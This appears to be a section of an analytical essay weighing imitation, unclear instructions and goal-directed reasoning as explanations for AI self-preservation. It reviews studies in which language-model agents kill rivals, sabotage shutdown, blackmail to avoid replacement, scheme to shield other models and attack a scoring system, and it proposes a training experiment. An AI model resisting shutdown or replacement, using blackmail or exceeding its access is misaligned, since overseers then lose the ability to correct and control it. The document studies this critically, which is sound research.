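Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied actions instead. They put eight language models in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares with sources of energy. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 units from each source, and died when its energy ran out. It could share energy with other agents, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the basic version, the researchers gave the agents no goal.

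In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent.

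The researchers take this fall as a sign that the earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, since GPT-4o attacked less once it was told that it was playing. But a model that was only continuing a story would also behave differently if the genre changed. The prompts included many cues for a story, such as statements that agents could "die" and could "attack and kill", a list of each agent's parent and descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder words, but the other cues remained.

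The samples are also small, probably six trials per condition, since the percentages are all multiples of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with or without the extra sentence.

In a second test, the researchers did assign a goal. They told agents to collect a treasure in the north within 20 steps, and in some trials warned them that the route crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept going in every trial.

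The assigned goal does not explain the retreats well. An agent that cared only about the treasure had nothing to lose by trying, because staying behind guaranteed failure. An unclear instruction might explain them, since nobody had said whether the treasure was worth dying for, and a helpful assistant could reasonably assume it wasn't. The agents might also have been imitating cautious people. Masumori and Ikegami favour something close to this explanation, and suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival. Their account is plausible, but they had no model trained on other material for comparison.

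Some prompts invite role-play even more openly. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a prompt that describes a "scenario simulation" and offers two strategies. The model is asked for both the thoughts it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. This wording implies that the model has hidden thoughts, and a model that is good at fiction can easily make them up.

### Models that resist being switched off

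Shutdown tests give a model a task, so the model could be reasoning from its assigned goal. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown program to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* to find out why.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep requesting problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, so looking at a file first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

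| What the instructions told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

The model also complied every time the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. This design is better than the others at distinguishing the effects of an unclear instruction from those of a drive to survive. A strong drive should have shown up in the last row of the table, where the stakes for the model were highest, but it did not. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a mild preference for survival, and that the model may not have treated the threat as real. In 89 per cent of the cases where the model failed to comply despite advance warning, it raised the possibility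 that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

The results do not rule out that the model was reasoning from its assigned goal, as readers pointed out in the comments. One argued that, just as the convergence thesis predicts, the model tried to stay on because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In this reader's view, a clear order worked only because the model gave even higher priority to following orders. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow kind of convergence, tied to a task that a user had set. They would worry much more about a model that tried to survive whatever its task was, because a user could not remove that tendency by rewording a prompt.

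The reader seems right about the convergence thesis, which never required a constant wish to survive. An agent fits Bostrom's definition if it works out in each new task that it needs to stay on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly argues that training a model to finish tasks well may make it protect itself as a side effect. So the experiment gives the pursuit claim some support, but only for goals that are lists of jobs to complete, which are a tiny fraction of possible goals.

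Unclear instructions don't fully explain shutdown resistance either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) also found that wording made a great difference, but some models kept interfering with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

Other tests remove the assigned goal. In an Anthropic experiment quoted by a reader of the DeepMind post, most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, although they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. An assigned goal therefore cannot explain the blackmail. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. The scenario also included an executive having an affair, and a model could have learned from thrillers that blackmail often follows.

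Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished in a Google DeepMind team's tests when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Researchers in California did not stress a goal's importance either, yet their models still protected other models from shutdown. Protecting a colleague is a familiar human motive and does not obviously help with a task, so inheritance from humans may explain this behavior better than usefulness does, unless the models expected something in return.

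Behavior outside deliberate tests of survival is no easier to interpret. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to understand the program that scored their work. They may have been reasoning from an assigned task, following a habit learned from rewards, or acting on something like the motive of a student who breaks into the exam office. The incident had no comparison group that could distinguish between these explanations.

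### Changing what models read

The most direct way to check for inheritance is to change the training text and train the model again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, which was about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

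They then asked each model, as "an AI assistant", to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. The bad option was usually an action, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, that would help with many goals. Only some of the questions matched the invented documents.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
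| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing the text about AI that the models were trained on therefore changed how often they chose the convergent means, which is strong evidence that models inherit such choices from text. The effect also lasted through later training. With a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on text about good AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. However, random guessing would give a bad choice half the time, so the first and third models were not much worse than guessing on the matching questions. The experiment is therefore more convincing evidence that text can reduce bad choices than that it can increase them.

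Tice and colleagues removed writing about machines from the training data but kept writing about people. Their filtered model still learned from millions of pages by and about humans who fear death and want promotion, so the experiment cannot show how much of the model's behavior came from those pages.

A much smaller amount of text can have an effect later in training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treated staying in operation as worthwhile. For example, when asked whether it was alive, a model was trained to say that it wasn't biologically alive but that shutdown would lose unfinished work. Tests in 36 conversations of up to eight turns each showed that the behavior carried over to new situations. In one conversation that a judge rated 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued for its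 survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone. It had learned from examples to want to survive, or at least to argue as if it did, rather than working out that survival was useful.

### Two consequences for the argument from history

If models inherit human motives, human history is a better guide to what they will do than to what an agent that counts sand will do. Someone who wants to know whether a language model will seek better tools could reasonably look at what people have done in a similar position. But models that inherit our motives are not an independent test of the convergence thesis, because their behavior adds little to the evidence we already have from human history.

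The calculation for human societies also applies here, with q, the probability of agreement from shared causes, replaced by w, the probability that a language model has inherited enough human motivation to seek some means regardless of its goal. If the model hasn't inherited that motivation, we assume it seeks the means only if the convergence thesis is true. Starting from a 50 per cent belief in the thesis, the probability that the model seeks the means is w + (1 − w)/2, and seeing it do so raises the belief to 1/(1 + w). A higher w therefore makes this behaviour more likely but weaker evidence for the thesis.

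| w | Probability that the model seeks the means | Belief in the thesis if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 56% |

The more confident we are that models inherit human motives, the better we can predict their behavior from human history, but the less those predictions, when they come true, count as evidence about what AI systems with arbitrary goals would pursue.

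If heavy reinforcement learning erodes the inheritance, w falls, history becomes a worse guide to what models will do, and their behavior becomes a better test of the thesis. The test would still be imperfect, because reinforcement learning is itself a shared cause of their behavior. Companies reward their models for finishing long tasks, and a model that stays on and keeps its tools will finish more of them. If such models all behaved this way, that would support the usefulness claim, but the rewards could have trained the habit into them directly, much as natural selection built it into us.

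Nobody has measured w. The human-like discounting and the experiments on pretraining text suggest it is well above zero for models from 2025. It could be different for the newest models, which have had more reinforcement learning, and it may differ between survival, status and technology.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The test with randomly drawn goals could also distinguish between imitation, unclear instructions and reasoning from a goal if researchers varied the models' training data. They would train two groups of models of equal size, one on ordinary human writing and the other only on computer-generated material, such as logs of a simulated world and proofs in formal logic. Both groups would then learn a simple code for stating goals.

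The researchers would draw a few hundred goals before running any tests. Building tools and keeping the battery charged would help with some goals, such as collecting as many blue tiles as possible, but not with others, such as painting one tile red and doing nothing else. Each agent would be alone in the world, so rivalry could not explain its behavior, and the messages would describe a battery level rather than death. In the main version, nobody would tell the agent to shut down or to stay on.

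If only one explanation were at work, agents would protect their batteries in these cases:

| Explanation | Human text, battery helps the goal | Human text, battery is no help | No human text, battery helps the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unclear order to shut down | No | No | No |
| Reasoning from the assigned goal | Yes | No | Yes |

If self-protection results from an unclear order, there should be none in this version, because it contains no order. In a second version, the researchers would add one, first worded vaguely and then with a clear statement that it takes priority over everything else, as the DeepMind team did. They could also repeat the whole design with an expensive tool in place of the battery, which would test the part of the thesis that the argument from history is about.

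Real models would probably show a mixture. Suppose models trained on human text protected their batteries for 80 per cent of the goals that needed a battery and 50 per cent of those that didn't, while the other group did so for 40 and 5 per cent. The 45-point difference between the groups on goals that didn't need a battery would measure inheritance. The 35-point difference within the second group would support the pursuit claim, because human motives could not have produced it. The researchers could test whether reinforcement learning erodes the inheritance by giving the text-trained models increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks and checking whether they protected their batteries less often for goals that didn't need one.

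Detecting a difference as small as that between 50 and 60 per cent would take nearly 400 runs in each group, by the usual statistical standards. The researchers would also need several separately trained models per group, because runs of one model share its quirks. That would be expensive, since Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on advanced chips for each of their models.

The hardest problem would be making the two groups equally able. A model trained without any human text might leave its battery flat because it was bad at planning, and the researchers could mistake this for a lack of interest in survival. To check, they could directly reward copies of the models in both groups for charging the battery and building the tool, then compare the groups only on tasks that both had proved able to do. People would still have to write the list of goals, and their choices would affect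 the overall percentages much more than the comparison between goals that need a battery and goals that don't.
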